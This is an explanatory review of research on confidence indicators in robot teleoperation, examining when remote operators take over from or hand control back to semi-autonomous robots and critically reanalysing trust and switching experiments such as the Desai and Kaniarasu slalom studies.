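# Real-time confidence indicators in robot teleoperation and operators' switching between autonomous and manual control

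## What does a remote operator see, and what do they choose between?

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from somewhere else, usually through a camera feed and a screen. Rescue teams and nuclear plant workers use it to send machines into places too dangerous to enter, and delivery companies use it to help small robots along city pavements. Many of these robots can also drive themselves for part of a job, so the operator has to decide whether to steer or let the robot drive.

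Some interfaces are meant to help with that decision by displaying a confidence indicator, which shows during the task how well the robot's sensors or autonomous driving are working. A few experiments have tested whether it helps operators choose better moments to take control and to give it back.

### A robot, a screen and a button

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a set-up in which an operator uses a laptop, a joypad and a mouse to take a simulated wheeled robot to the far end of an 11 by 13.5 metre arena and back. The operator sees the arena only through the laptop screen. The left side shows live video from the robot's front camera, along with the current mode and the robot's status. The right side shows a map with walls in black, the destination as a blue arrow, the robot's planned path in green, and,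 in red, the spots where its laser scanner detects something solid.

The operator can steer the robot with the joypad, or click a point on the map and let the robot plan a route and follow it. A button on the joypad switches between the two. In the simplest version of the system, only the operator can make that switch.

When the robot enters one part of the arena, the experimenters add random noise to the laser's distance readings, which degrades the robot's estimate of its own position and its ability to avoid obstacles. In another part, they hand the operator ten cards, each with pictures of two three-dimensional objects, and ask whether the two are the same object rotated or mirror images. Operators therefore have a reason to steer by hand when the readings are noisy and to let the robot drive while they work on the cards. Sensors also fail on working robots. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots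 still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes a collision in Chicago in which three internal sensors on a delivery robot failed simultaneously.

### The terms

In autonomous mode, the robot decides where to go, or how to reach a point the operator has set, while the operator watches. In operator-led mode, the operator steers. Under manual control, the robot carries out the joypad commands unchanged. Under assisted or shared control, software adjusts those commands, for example by slowing the robot in front of a wall. Chiou and colleagues describe shared control as a weighted blend of the operator's command and the robot's own. At one extreme the operator's command passes through unchanged, and at the other the robot's command replaces it. The weight can vary while the operator stays in the same mode.

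A mode switch is any change between autonomous and operator-led mode. A takeover is a switch out of autonomous mode, and a hand-back is a switch into it. The mode the operator switches to in a takeover matters. Chiou's operators fell back on manual control. In the experiment behind *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, by Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, people drove a real robot through a slalom course and fell back on a shared mode, which is presumably a smaller step than switching to manual control.

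Reliability is how often the robot's autonomous actions are correct in a given period. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review chapter by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, distinguishes it from faults. Studies of reliability typically give the machine a constant error rate and average over a session, whereas a fault is a single drastic event, such as a controller failure. The slalom experiment falls between the two because the robot's reliability dipped at locations the experimenters had fixed in advance and later recovered. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the operator the running total of errors and the penalty.

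*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the usual definition of trust: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means leaving the robot in autonomous mode. The two often go together, but an operator may trust the robot and still keep using the joypad because there is no time to set a destination. Another may distrust it and let it drive because the cards have arrived. Button presses are therefore evidence about trust but not proof of it, so some researchers also ask operators about their trust repeatedly during a run.

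Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire after the run. Chiou and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a common one.

### Why the choice is hard

A front camera provides what robotics researchers call a keyhole view, which shows the corridor ahead but gives little sense of how close the robot's side is to the door frame. Looking around also takes effort. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) points out that operators may have to decide whether to move the robot, turn the camera, change views or stop until they understand where they are. When the robot pauses in autonomous mode, the operator often cannot tell from the video whether it has lost its position or detected an obstacle that the camera doesn't show.

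According to *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), one person often supervises several robots through adjacent camera feeds on a single screen, either watching continuously or responding to alerts. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots, says that trained remote operators monitor its machines continuously and intervene when needed. Operators' work is shifting further from driving to watching. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that Coco Robotics designed its latest model to drive itself, whereas earlier models relied on remote drivers. An operator who seldom steers may have to work out what is happening before taking over.

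The operator also needs to know whether the robot will do better than they would, in this spot, over the next half minute. Lewis and colleagues describe a simple rule from earlier research, that people choose automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and manual control otherwise. They add that the rule did not hold in every study. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists two causes of bad choices, which are misjudging the value of the automated or manual option and failing to notice that there is a choice. The right choice can also change during a run, because the noise worsens the robot's performance and the cards worsen the operator's.

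Lee and See identify a further difficulty that affects only hand-backs. While the robot drives, the operator can watch it succeed or fail. After a takeover, the operator no longer gets this evidence and cannot see whether the robot would now manage well. One way to find out, which Lee and See call exploratory behaviour, is to hand control back and watch, at some risk to the task. A short, unsuccessful hand-back is therefore sometimes a sensible test.

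### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two basic errors misuse (over-reliance on automation) and disuse (under-reliance, through neglect or underuse), and the literature still uses these terms. A remote operator over-relies by staying in autonomous mode when steering manually would go better, and under-relies by steering when the robot would do better.

Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of over-reliance. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. According to Chiou and colleagues, the robots sent into the damaged buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 had various autonomous capabilities, but the people in charge did not trust them enough to use them and deployed the robots under pure manual control. The operators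 were plant workers with brief training, who drove for many hours in hazmat suits. This was clearly low reliance, but only probably *under*-reliance, because it is hard to say whether the autonomy would have coped in those buildings.

These labels suit people or organisations with settled habits. They fit less well when the machine's reliability changes within a run, because the same operator can rely on it too much and, a minute later, too little. The operator then needs high temporal specificity, which is Lee and See's term for how closely trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment. They write that poor temporal specificity acts as a time delay.

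### What a well-timed switch is

A switch is well timed if it happens close to when the other mode becomes better. Suppose a 180-second run starts in autonomous mode. The robot's reliability falls at 60 s, when it drives into a patch of sensor noise, and recovers at 100 s. The operator steers better than the robot during the dip and worse outside it. The operator takes over at 85 s and hands control back at 140 s.

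The takeover delay is the time from the fall in reliability to the takeover: 85 − 60 = 25 s. The hand-back delay is the time from the recovery to the hand-back: 140 − 100 = 40 s. The system therefore spent 65 s in the worse mode, first with an unreliable robot driving and later with the operator doing work that the robot would have done better. The operator steered for 55 s, but improved on the robot's driving only in the 15 s between 85 s and 100 s.

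Without further information, an operator cannot avoid some of the takeover delay. If the robot meets a turn every 12 seconds during the dip and gets the turns at 72 s and 84 s wrong, an operator who takes over at 85 s has responded to the visible evidence quickly, one second after the second mistake, but is still 25 seconds late.

Studies often score control in simpler ways. Chiou and colleagues measure the number of mode switches and the percentage of time in autonomous mode. *AURA* (2026), a paper on shared autonomy for robots in city streets, reports the percentage of time under human control and the number of takeovers per unit of time. These are reasonable measures of how much human effort a system uses but poor measures of timing, as a comparison of four imaginary operators on the same run shows.

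| Operator | Takeover | Hand-back | Switches | Time in autonomous mode | Time in the worse mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect timing | 60 s | 100 s | 2 | 140 s | 0 s |
| The example | 85 s | 140 s | 2 | 125 s | 65 s |
| Forty seconds late both times | 100 s | 140 s | 2 | 140 s | 80 s |
| Never switches | none | none | 0 | 180 s | 40 s |

The operator who switches forty seconds late both times is in the wrong mode for the whole period from 60 s to 140 s. That operator still has the same number of switches and the same time in autonomous mode as the one who switches perfectly, so these two measures can't distinguish them.

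In the last row, someone who ignored the button altogether spent less time in the worse mode than the operator in the example, who noticed the trouble and acted on it. This is because the late hand-back added more seconds in the worse mode than the takeover saved. But those seconds are not equally harmful. An unreliable robot can hit a wall, while a capable operator who steers needlessly mostly loses time and attention. Reporting the two delays separately is therefore better than relying on their sum.

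The measured delay also depends on when timing starts. Driving research measures takeover time, where *takeover* often means a response to the car's request that the driver resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such studies, treats the form of the request as one factor that affects takeover. Kaniarasu and colleagues measure the time from the most recent warning to the switch. In the example, if a warning sounded right after the second wrong turn at 84 s, their measure would give one second, while the takeover delay is 25 seconds.

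Operators can also switch too early. Chiou and colleagues note that operators sometimes take over as soon as noise appears in the sensors, because they expect the robot's driving to suffer. In the example, a takeover at 50 s would have a delay of −10 s. Taking over ten seconds early is a small drawback if trouble follows, because the operator is ready for it, but the takeover is unnecessary if no trouble comes.

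### What a confidence indicator could change

An indicator that dropped at 60 s would give the operator a reason to act before the first wrong turn, and could shorten the takeover delay by most of the 25 seconds. It might also prevent needless takeovers, because an operator who sees the robot stop for no visible cause while its confidence is still high has some reason to wait a little longer.

Operators have the least information when deciding whether to return control to the robot, so an indicator could in principle help most there, though much depends on what it measures. A reading of sensor quality can continue under manual control, because the laser keeps scanning regardless of who is steering, so the operator could see the recovery at 100 s. A reading based on the robot's recent success at driving itself can't update until the robot drives again. Either reading is an estimate, and a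 false drop could cause a needless takeover.

The display also takes attention, which the operator was already short of. Zhou and colleagues list four things that predict where a supervisor looks: how much an area stands out, how likely something is to happen there, how valuable it is to see it, and how much effort the glance takes. A small, steady gauge in a corner of the screen doesn't stand out much, so an operator busy with the cards may miss the drop altogether. The operator will notice a large flashing one, but will also look away from the video more, including many times when the robot is doing fine. An alert, a message that appears only when the robot's software determines that the operator should act, requires less watching but leaves the operator with nothing to consult between messages.

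## When do operators switch if the robot shows no confidence?

Without a confidence indicator, an operator has to judge the robot by watching for mistakes in its driving. To test how people do this, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, made a real robot's autonomous driving worse for part of a run. Kaniarasu and colleagues reanalysed the data from this slalom experiment.

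### A slalom with planned mistakes

Participants had to get the robot through a course of gates quickly and without collisions, passing each gate on a particular side, while also doing secondary tasks. Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013), in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, describe two modes, an autonomous one and a shared one in which the participant drove "with some safety guarding". The experimenters had programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at some gates. According to Lewis and colleagues, the boxes in this series of experiments carried labels that the operator could read through the robot's camera, and QR codes that the robot supposedly read. A planned mistake therefore looked like a misread code, and an attentive operator could in principle anticipate it.

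The unreliable stretch came early, midway or late, depending on the run. Desai and colleagues varied the order of these patterns so that practice would not favour one of them. They also kept the workload high, so that participants needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. This made them pay attention to the robot's driving, but it limits what the results can show about free choice, because someone who stayed in autonomous mode after a wrong turn may have trusted the robot or may have had no time to steer.

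Drops in reliability changed participants' trust, when and how often they switched, and how well they thought they had done. Drops midway through a run led to more switching. Lewis and colleagues report that trust, measured by a questionnaire after each run, fell most when the drop came in the middle or at the end. The timing of the questionnaire may partly explain this. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco draws on the team's later experiments, which also tracked trust during the run, to argue that answers given afterward can hide the effect of an early drop.

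Desai and colleagues also ran a regression on factors related to the robot, the person and the scenario. They found that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator might therefore trust the robot more after one run than another, even if it drove equally well in both, because of what the operator did. However, a regression can't show whether taking over lowers trust or people take over because their trust is already low.

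A later experiment, reported in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had a similar result. Participants supervised a robot on a collection task while doing a tracking task of their own.

In this 2024 paper, mean trust was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help and 6.6 after it failed. It was lowest, at 6.17, after participants interrupted the robot. Judging by the averages, about nine in ten interruptions came on the more complex trials, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because on those trials trust was still lower after an interruption (6.29) than after a failure (6.68). Cause and effect are unclear here too, since people presumably interrupt a robot they already expect to fail.

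### Nine switches in ten followed no warning

Kaniarasu and colleagues wanted signs of falling trust that a robot could detect without a questionnaire. They used the three patterns with a drop in reliability and the audio warnings that followed each wrong turn, and defined two measures:

- **Time between events** is the time between two consecutive events, where an event is a warning or a switch. For a switch that follows a warning, it runs from the most recent warning to the switch.
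- **Number of prior warnings** is how many warnings the participant has heard since the last switch. It returns to zero at every switch.

In the earlier example, warnings followed the wrong turns at 72 s and 84 s, and the operator took over at 85 s, so the number of prior warnings is two.

Very few switches followed a warning at all:

| Drop in reliability | Switches | After a warning | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
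| Early | 125 | 11 | 8.8% |
| Midway | 181 | 17 | 9.4% |
| Late | 94 | 11 | 11.7% |
| Total | 400 | 39 | 9.8% |

These counts include switches in both directions, and operators have little reason to hand control back to the robot after a warning. Takeovers and hand-backs alternate, so roughly half of the 400 switches were takeovers. Even if all 39 switches that followed a warning were takeovers, about four in five takeovers had some other cause.

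Some of the switches operators made without a warning may have been well timed. The warning sounded only after a wrong turn, so an operator who read the label on a box and saw the robot heading for the wrong side could take over before the turn and never hear the warning. Operators may have made other unwarned switches when a secondary task began or ended, or out of general unease. Kaniarasu and colleagues don't separate these cases, so we can't tell from the table how many of the 361 unwarned switches were well timed.

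Some switches may have rested on very little evidence. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people watching a simulated robot judged its reliability before they had seen enough to be confident. Suppose a robot normally makes 90% of its turns correctly, but only 50% during dips in reliability, which take up a tenth of a run. After one wrong turn, the chance that the robot is in a dip is 36%. After two in a row, it is about 74%. An operator who takes over after the first mistake is therefore probably reacting to a chance error rather than a dip, although taking over can still be sensible if another mistake would have serious consequences.

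### Less trust, more autonomy

Among participants who switched after a warning, Kaniarasu and colleagues found that those who had received more prior warnings responded more slowly to the latest one (a correlation of 0.475) and trusted the robot less on the questionnaire after the run (−0.40). They also spent more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42), which is surprising given their lower trust. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people faced with repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own, so they settle for the easier way of driving.

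There is some support for the first half of this, since the drops in reliability affected how participants rated their own performance. Mason and colleagues also saw a clear case of misplaced blame in a separate study, in which 12 people drove a small robot through a floor maze while following its directions. One participant went the wrong way and then gave the robot low trust ratings for heading in the wrong direction, although it had recommended the most efficient route. This was only one participant, and the confusion lowered trust, with no sign that it increased reliance. Kaniarasu and colleagues report no measure of whom the slalom participants blamed.

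The way the measures work may be enough to explain the result. The robot's planned mistakes occur in autonomous mode, and the count of warnings restarts at each switch, so participants who stay in autonomous mode longer will tend to collect more warnings before switching. Suppose the robot makes mistakes at 72 s, 84 s and 96 s. A participant who takes over after the first mistake has one prior warning. A participant who waits for the third has three, has spent at least 12 more seconds in autonomous mode, and may well trust the robot less after seeing it fail three times. This could happen without either participant being confused about who made the mistakes.

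People also keep using a robot they know is unreliable. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023) had 13 people use a remote robot arm to sort three objects into coloured boxes, which took six actions. In autonomous mode the arm did all six, and the operator could switch to manual control to correct it. The experimenters planned one to three errors per trial. Most participants still left five or six actions to the robot and took over only to fix an error. When errors were frequent, a few participants used the autonomous mode for only one or two actions.

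Their reasons had more to do with effort than confusion. One participant said that with more autonomy they could "focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable". Twelve of the 13 were more willing to use the robot's autonomy when it missed grasps or misplaced objects, which were easy errors to correct, than when it chose the wrong object or box. Three disliked the autonomous mode because switching out of it to correct an error was tedious. Most participants let an unreliable robot carry on even though the task had no significant time pressure, which left them freer to choose than the slalom drivers.

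The correlations are also uncertain. The tests on the warned switches have 26 degrees of freedom for error, which would fit about 32 switches divided among six combinations of drop and direction, or around five in each. If the correlations rest on a similar number, the 95% confidence interval around −0.40 runs from about −0.66 to −0.06. Lewis and colleagues also think that the trust questionnaire may measure a person's general willingness to trust automation more than their trust in a particular system. They cite a study in which changes in reliability shifted scores on other scales but not on this one.

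### Were people slower after early drops or midway ones?

Kaniarasu and colleagues make two statements about speed that seem to conflict. Citing the original analysis by Desai and colleagues, they write that switches away from autonomous mode were "twice as slow" after midway drops as after early ones. But they conclude from their own analysis that people took longer to recognise a drop when it came near the start.

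The first statement is about takeovers in general, most of which followed no warning, and Kaniarasu and colleagues don't say when the timing starts. The second is only about switches that followed a warning, timed from the latest warning. Both could be true of the same drivers. Suppose an early drop begins at 20 s, warnings sound at 22 s and 30 s, and the operator takes over at 40 s. In another run, a midway drop begins at 80 s, the only warning sounds at 116 s, and the operator takes over at 120 s. The operator is slower in the midway run when timed from the drop (40 s against 20 s), but slower in the early run when timed from the latest warning (10 s against 4 s).

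The second statement has another weakness. The long times are for a combination that Kaniarasu and colleagues label "Auto-B", where B is the early drop, but they don't make clear whether "Auto" means switching out of autonomous mode or into it. Their conclusion about recognising a drop requires the first meaning. If "Auto" means switching into autonomous mode, the long times are for handing control back to the robot and don't show how quickly anyone noticed that it was failing.

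On their other measure, people received more warnings before switching when the drop came early. The difference was statistically significant, but it combines takeovers with hand-backs. The timing of a drop evidently affects switching, but it is still unclear which kind of drop produces the longer takeover delay, measured from the moment reliability falls.

### What people look for

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) looked directly at what prompts people to step in. Its 27 participants watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels autonomously. They saw a 3D map, the planned path, camera feeds and a panel with connection status and errors. In three tunnels the robot eventually got stuck, and in the other it passed up an unexplored passage for one it had already covered. Participants could intervene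 once per tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to, which is a smaller step than a takeover because the robot still does the driving.

The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who waited until closer to the planned failure. Novices mentioned visible signs, such as the robot stopping, getting close to a wall or returning to areas it had already covered. The more experienced participants gave the robot time to recover. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced participant who had stepped in sooner admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

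Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward from each intervention. The robot covered more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In the tunnel with the neglected passage, the robot did better without human help. Novices intervened early, but they also chose worse points, and in one tunnel they directed the robot into the narrow passage where it was due to get stuck, so their timing may not have been the problem.

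The difference between the groups is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. The analysis has 96 degrees of freedom for error, the number that results from treating the 108 interventions as independent, but each of the 27 participants contributed four. There were also only five experienced participants.

Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced participants. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.17. If people follow the rule from earlier research and take over whenever their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the robot, confident novices will take over too often.

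In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined the moment of takeover in more detail. Over 24 runs, eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, correcting it when they thought it necessary. For each task, the researchers trained a separate program to estimate V\*, the value of a situation, which is higher when the robot is closer to success. This let them compare two explanations of when people step in.

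A lack of progress explained takeovers much better than a single bad action did. People stepped in after the value had levelled off or fallen, as measured by its change over the last *k* steps, V\*(now) − V\*(*k* steps ago). If they were reacting to a single bad action, the gap between the robot's chosen action and the best available one should have been larger at takeovers than at other moments, but it was nearly the same.

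The participants were watching a robot in training, which fails often, and the researchers tuned the window length (*k*) and the threshold for poor progress on human data. Still, the result agrees with what the tunnel participants said about stalled and backtracking robots. It also implies some unavoidable delay, since an operator needs time to see that progress has stopped. The cue would be of little use in the slalom, where a robot that turns the wrong way at full speed doesn't stall.

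People also do not always fix the problems they notice. In the same data, the value did not consistently rise after they took over, and their corrections were often worse than the actions the trained program would have chosen.

Most of the tunnel participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help than spot trouble themselves, and all but two said they would help if asked. Jiang and colleagues describe the preference as strongest among novices, but they found no significant effect of expertise in their test. The robot never asked for help during the study, so participants were giving opinions about a feature they had not tried.

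### Handing control back

There is much less evidence about what prompts operators to return control to the robot. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) summarise the slalom experiment as finding that participants waited longer to return to autonomous mode once reliability improved than they had waited to leave it. This would be expected if people can't see how well the robot would drive while they are steering. But the same summary also describes participants switching *to* autonomous mode when the reliability of the assistance dropped. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment that made the autonomous mode unreliable, so the summary is weak support on its own.

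The best account of how people decide when to switch comes from interviews. *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process*, by Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn, describes a 2018 experiment in which 11 people looked for supply drops on a simulated island while monitoring a vehicle that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden human driver. At 12 places, rough or blocked roads made the vehicle stop or behave erratically, and the participant had to decide whether to drive it manually.

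Participants said they based takeovers on the vehicle's speed and how serious the obstruction was, the same sort of visible signs that the tunnel participants used. Before handing control back, they looked for a straight road ahead on the main display or the small map, and considered whether the robot had rejected a hand-back before. It could do so if, for example, the operator had not yet cleared the obstacle. One participant said they had learned by trial and error that the robot would not accept control around sharp bends, so they drove on until the road was straight.

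Most rejections came between 5 and 20 minutes into trials that lasted about 40. Participants who had many rejections spent longer in manual control and put more effort into working out what the robot could do. The study had 11 participants, used a human in place of the robot and collected participants' accounts afterwards, so it can't be used to estimate how many seconds a rejection adds. The findings do suggest that hand-backs run late because people learned from each refusal to wait for an easier stretch of road than the robot may have needed.

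A rejection is also a crude confidence signal. It is unusual because it reaches the operator during manual control, when there is no autonomous driving to watch. Participants could tell from it that the robot would not drive there, but not why, and most wanted the reason shown with the error message.

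## What changed when the robot showed its confidence?

In the island experiment, operators learned the robot's assessment of a stretch of road only when it did not accept control. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) compared operators who drove a slalom course with a confidence indicator to a group who drove it without one. The operators with the indicator allocated control better and switched modes more often, but they reported a higher workload and trusted the robot no more than the other group did. Desai and colleagues concluded that feedback changes how people allocate control "independent of trust".

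### How the experiment worked

The fullest description of the method is in a chapter by Yanco, Desai, Drury and Steinfeld in *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2016). The robot, an ATRV-JR about 0.7 metres wide, drove up and down an 18.3-metre hallway course containing five boxes, with 0.9 metres of free space on either side of each box. A run covered about 61 metres. The top speed was 0.12 metres per second in both modes, so a run took at least eight and a half minutes.

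The operator-led mode was again the assisted one, in which the operator could easily override the robot and the screen showed which way the robot planned to go. The researchers chose this mode to keep operators informed about the robot's behaviour after a takeover. It removes part of the difficulty with hand-backs that Lee and See describe, because operators could see the robot's planned direction while they steered. A confidence indicator might help more, or work less well, where the operator-led mode is purely manual.

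The screen displayed what the robot had supposedly read from the code on each box, and the researchers told operators to check that the direction was correct. An operator could read a box's text label from about 0.9 metres away, a distance the robot covered in 7.5 seconds at top speed. To catch a mistake before the robot made it, the operator therefore had to compare the label with the screen at every box and react within a few seconds.

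The indicator showed the robot's confidence in its sensors at one of three levels: low, medium, or a top level, which meant only that the robot was working as intended. The robot wasn't reading the codes, so the researchers presumably scripted its confidence along with its mistakes. The chapter doesn't report how often the indicator dropped when the robot was making no mistakes. If it dropped exactly when the mistakes began, the experiment tested a more accurate indicator than most real robots could provide.

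According to Yanco's slides, eight of the 16 operators who had the indicator got "semantic" feedback and the other eight got "non-semantic" feedback. The names suggest that one version used symbols with an obvious meaning and the other used a more abstract signal, but this is a guess. Yanco summarizes the results for both versions together. With eight people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the versions only if that difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large.

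Operators had tasks besides driving. The chapter describes a search for four simulated victims, represented by tags on the walls, while Yanco's slides list a camera-placement task. Every 25 seconds, operators also reported whether their trust in the robot had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Both groups answered this question, so it can't explain the differences between them. But each run included the question at least 20 times, which probably made everyone watch the robot more closely than an ordinary operator would.

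The pay scheme rewarded good switching. Operators received $10 for taking part, up to $10 for performance and up to $10 for speed. They knew which factors affected their score but not the formula. They lost 20 of 100 points for each box passed on the wrong side, so three such errors left them with at most 40, below the 50 needed for the speed bonus. The first wrong turn added no time, but the next three added 60, 120 and 240 seconds, a total of seven minutes.

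Each operator completed five runs, the first of which was fully reliable. After every run, they filled in two trust questionnaires and the NASA Task Load Index.

### What does "better allocation" mean?

The operators with the indicator hit fewer objects, made fewer wrong turns, finished sooner and rated their own performance higher. The chapter reports that these differences were statistically significant, but not how large they were.

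The chapter also doesn't define its measure of control allocation, but another experiment in the same series gives a good idea of how the measure behaves. When the researchers changed the interface so that operators had a poorer sense of the robot's situation, the operators relied more on the autonomous mode and their control allocation improved. According to the chapter, this happened because the ideal strategy for the task used the autonomous mode more than the assisted one. The same operators took longer to finish and had a higher workload.

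An allocation score can therefore improve even if operators don't time their switches any better. In the hypothetical example, the operator who never switched spent less time in the worse mode than the one who noticed the trouble and switched late.

The hits and wrong turns are more informative. In autonomous mode, the robot's obstacle avoidance kept it from hitting anything, so hits could happen only while the operator was steering. The robot's planned wrong turns happened in autonomous mode. If operators had changed only how much they steered, one kind of error would have risen as the other fell. Both fell with the indicator, as we'd expect if operators took over where the robot was failing and let it drive elsewhere. We'd also expect this result from people who were better at steering and at reading labels.

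If the times include the penalties for wrong turns, then fewer wrong turns automatically shortened them, and the shorter times add less evidence than they seem to.

The reported results show that operators with the indicator switched more often, and suggest that they switched in better places, but they don't show how many seconds sooner anyone took over or whether operators handed control back faster. Suppose the robot's reliability falls at 200 s, just after it passes a box, and it reaches the next box at about 222 s. One operator sees the indicator drop and takes over at 202 s. Another has no indicator, reads the label and takes over at 217 s. Both prevent the wrong turn and both make one switch, so their results look the same even though the second operator took over 15 seconds later.

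### How can behaviour change if trust doesn't?

A person's trust in a robot can reflect how well it performs in general, while a confidence indicator gives information about the current moment. Suppose a robot gets 95% of its turns right for two-thirds of a run and 50% right for the remaining third, an average of 80%. An operator who knows only this average, and is willing to steer only when the robot's chance of success is below 70%, will never take over. With an accurate indicator, the same operator will take over during the bad third and hand control back afterwards. In both cases, the operator can still believe that the robot gets 80% of its turns right overall.

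This seems a sensible way to use an indicator. Similarly, when a colleague admits to being unsure about a piece of work, people often check it without thinking less of the colleague.

The researchers suggest other reasons why trust didn't rise. The indicator showed that the robot's confidence had fallen but not why, so it couldn't help operators understand how the robot worked. A more useful indicator might, in their example, tell operators that the robot has trouble reading labels at certain angles. The indicator also gave operators little reason to trust the robot more, since its highest level meant only that the robot was working as it should. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them, because no group saw reasons for the robot's low confidence or had an indicator that could report unusually good performance.

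The rest of the series gives some support to the claim that allocation changed independently of trust. The chapter in Mittu and colleagues reports no direct correlation between trust and control allocation, and presents this as a major difference between robots and other kinds of automation, where studies had always found one. But the task may be responsible. The researchers had designed it so that operators needed the autonomous mode, and the chapter acknowledges that this made the effects of lower trust less noticeable. It predicts that a loss of trust would bring a similar change in control allocation in a more balanced task. An operator who is free to steer all the time might respond to a low-confidence display by abandoning the autonomous mode altogether.

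### The two groups were 15 years apart in age

The bigger problem is that the people with and without an indicator took part in separate experiments. The researchers ran a baseline experiment and then compared later groups with it, so they didn't assign people to the two conditions at random. According to Yanco's slides, the group without an indicator had 12 people with a mean age of 37.4, and the group with one had 16 people with a mean age of 22.2.

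The slides also give the spread of ages in each group, 16.3 and 4.0 years, presumably as standard deviations. If so, random assignment would produce an age gap this large less than 1% of the time.

The same research team found that older participants tended to stay in the mode they were comfortable with and switched less. According to the chapter, older operators are more likely to allocate control badly and perform poorly. Older participants also often said that the payment mattered less to them, although they still wanted to do well. A younger group would therefore probably switch more, allocate control better and make fewer errors even without an indicator.

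Another experiment in the series makes this worry more serious. The researchers made the driving task easier for a different group and compared it with the same baseline. There is no mention of a confidence indicator in that experiment, yet most of the results match:

| Outcome | With the indicator | With an easier task | Expected from a younger group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control allocation | Better | Better | Better |
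| Mode switches | More | More | More |
| Hits and wrong turns | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time to finish | Shorter | Shorter | Probably shorter |
| Rating of own performance | Higher | Higher | Unclear |
| Workload | Higher | No reduction | Lower, if anything |
| Trust | No difference | No difference | Unclear |

The easier task and the confidence indicator may both have helped. An easier task leaves more attention for watching the robot, and an indicator makes the watching more efficient, so the two could reasonably have similar effects. But the two comparisons aren't independent evidence, because both use the same baseline group of only 12 people. If those people happened to switch rarely and drive badly, any group compared with them would look better.

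The increase in workload is the result that is hardest to explain by age. According to the chapter, younger people manage workload better, and the older participants' reluctance to switch may have increased their workload. Age alone should therefore have made workload lower in the younger indicator group, but it was higher.

Besides age, the groups could have differed in how familiar they were with robots. In the long-term experiment of the series, participants familiar with robots had a higher workload, allocated control better and trusted the robot less than those who weren't. If the younger group contained more such people, their familiarity could explain some of the extra workload and could have hidden an increase in trust caused by the indicator. It wouldn't explain the extra switching, since people familiar with robots switched less.

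The small samples are another reason to be cautious about the trust result. The researchers didn't detect a difference in trust between the two groups, but the indicator could still have raised or lowered trust by a moderate amount. Even if the groups' average trust had been identical, the data would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.8 standard deviations in either direction.

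It's still more likely than not that the indicator influenced switching. The researchers report that participants reacted to changes in the robot's confidence by "aggressively changing autonomy modes", which is more direct evidence than a difference between group averages. The evidence would be much stronger if they had counted the switches made within, say, five seconds after the indicator changed, or compared the same people with and without the display. The chapter also suggests that younger people should be easier to influence in how they allocate control, so any effect might be smaller among older operators.

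### Did the indicator improve trust?

The research team's report to its funder, the National Science Foundation, agrees with Yanco's slides and the chapter on workload but differs from them on trust. The report, which appears on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, includes among the project's discoveries that status feedback "can improve trust of a robot system but increases operator workload". Yanco's slides list "No difference in trust", and the chapter states that participants' trust did not increase.

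A companion report from the team's partners at Carnegie Mellon University, also on Grantome, contains the same claim in the same words. The two universities evidently shared the text about their joint project, so the companion report isn't independent evidence.

The statement to the funder may be a loose summary, or it may refer to another experiment, since the project produced 19 papers and "status feedback" could include more than a confidence indicator. The chapter and the slides are better evidence for the slalom experiment because they refer to a particular comparison, whereas the project report doesn't identify an experiment or give a figure.

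The two accounts could both be true, because trust can improve by becoming more accurate without increasing. In the two-page paper *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) argue that a user's real-time trust should ideally align with the robot's performance, which would limit both excessive and insufficient trust. They also describe measures of this alignment.

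The distinction matters because the slalom researchers' summary of real-time trust can hide alignment. They plotted each operator's answers over a run and calculated the area under the curve. The area measures how much trust an operator had over the run, but curves with different shapes can have the same area.

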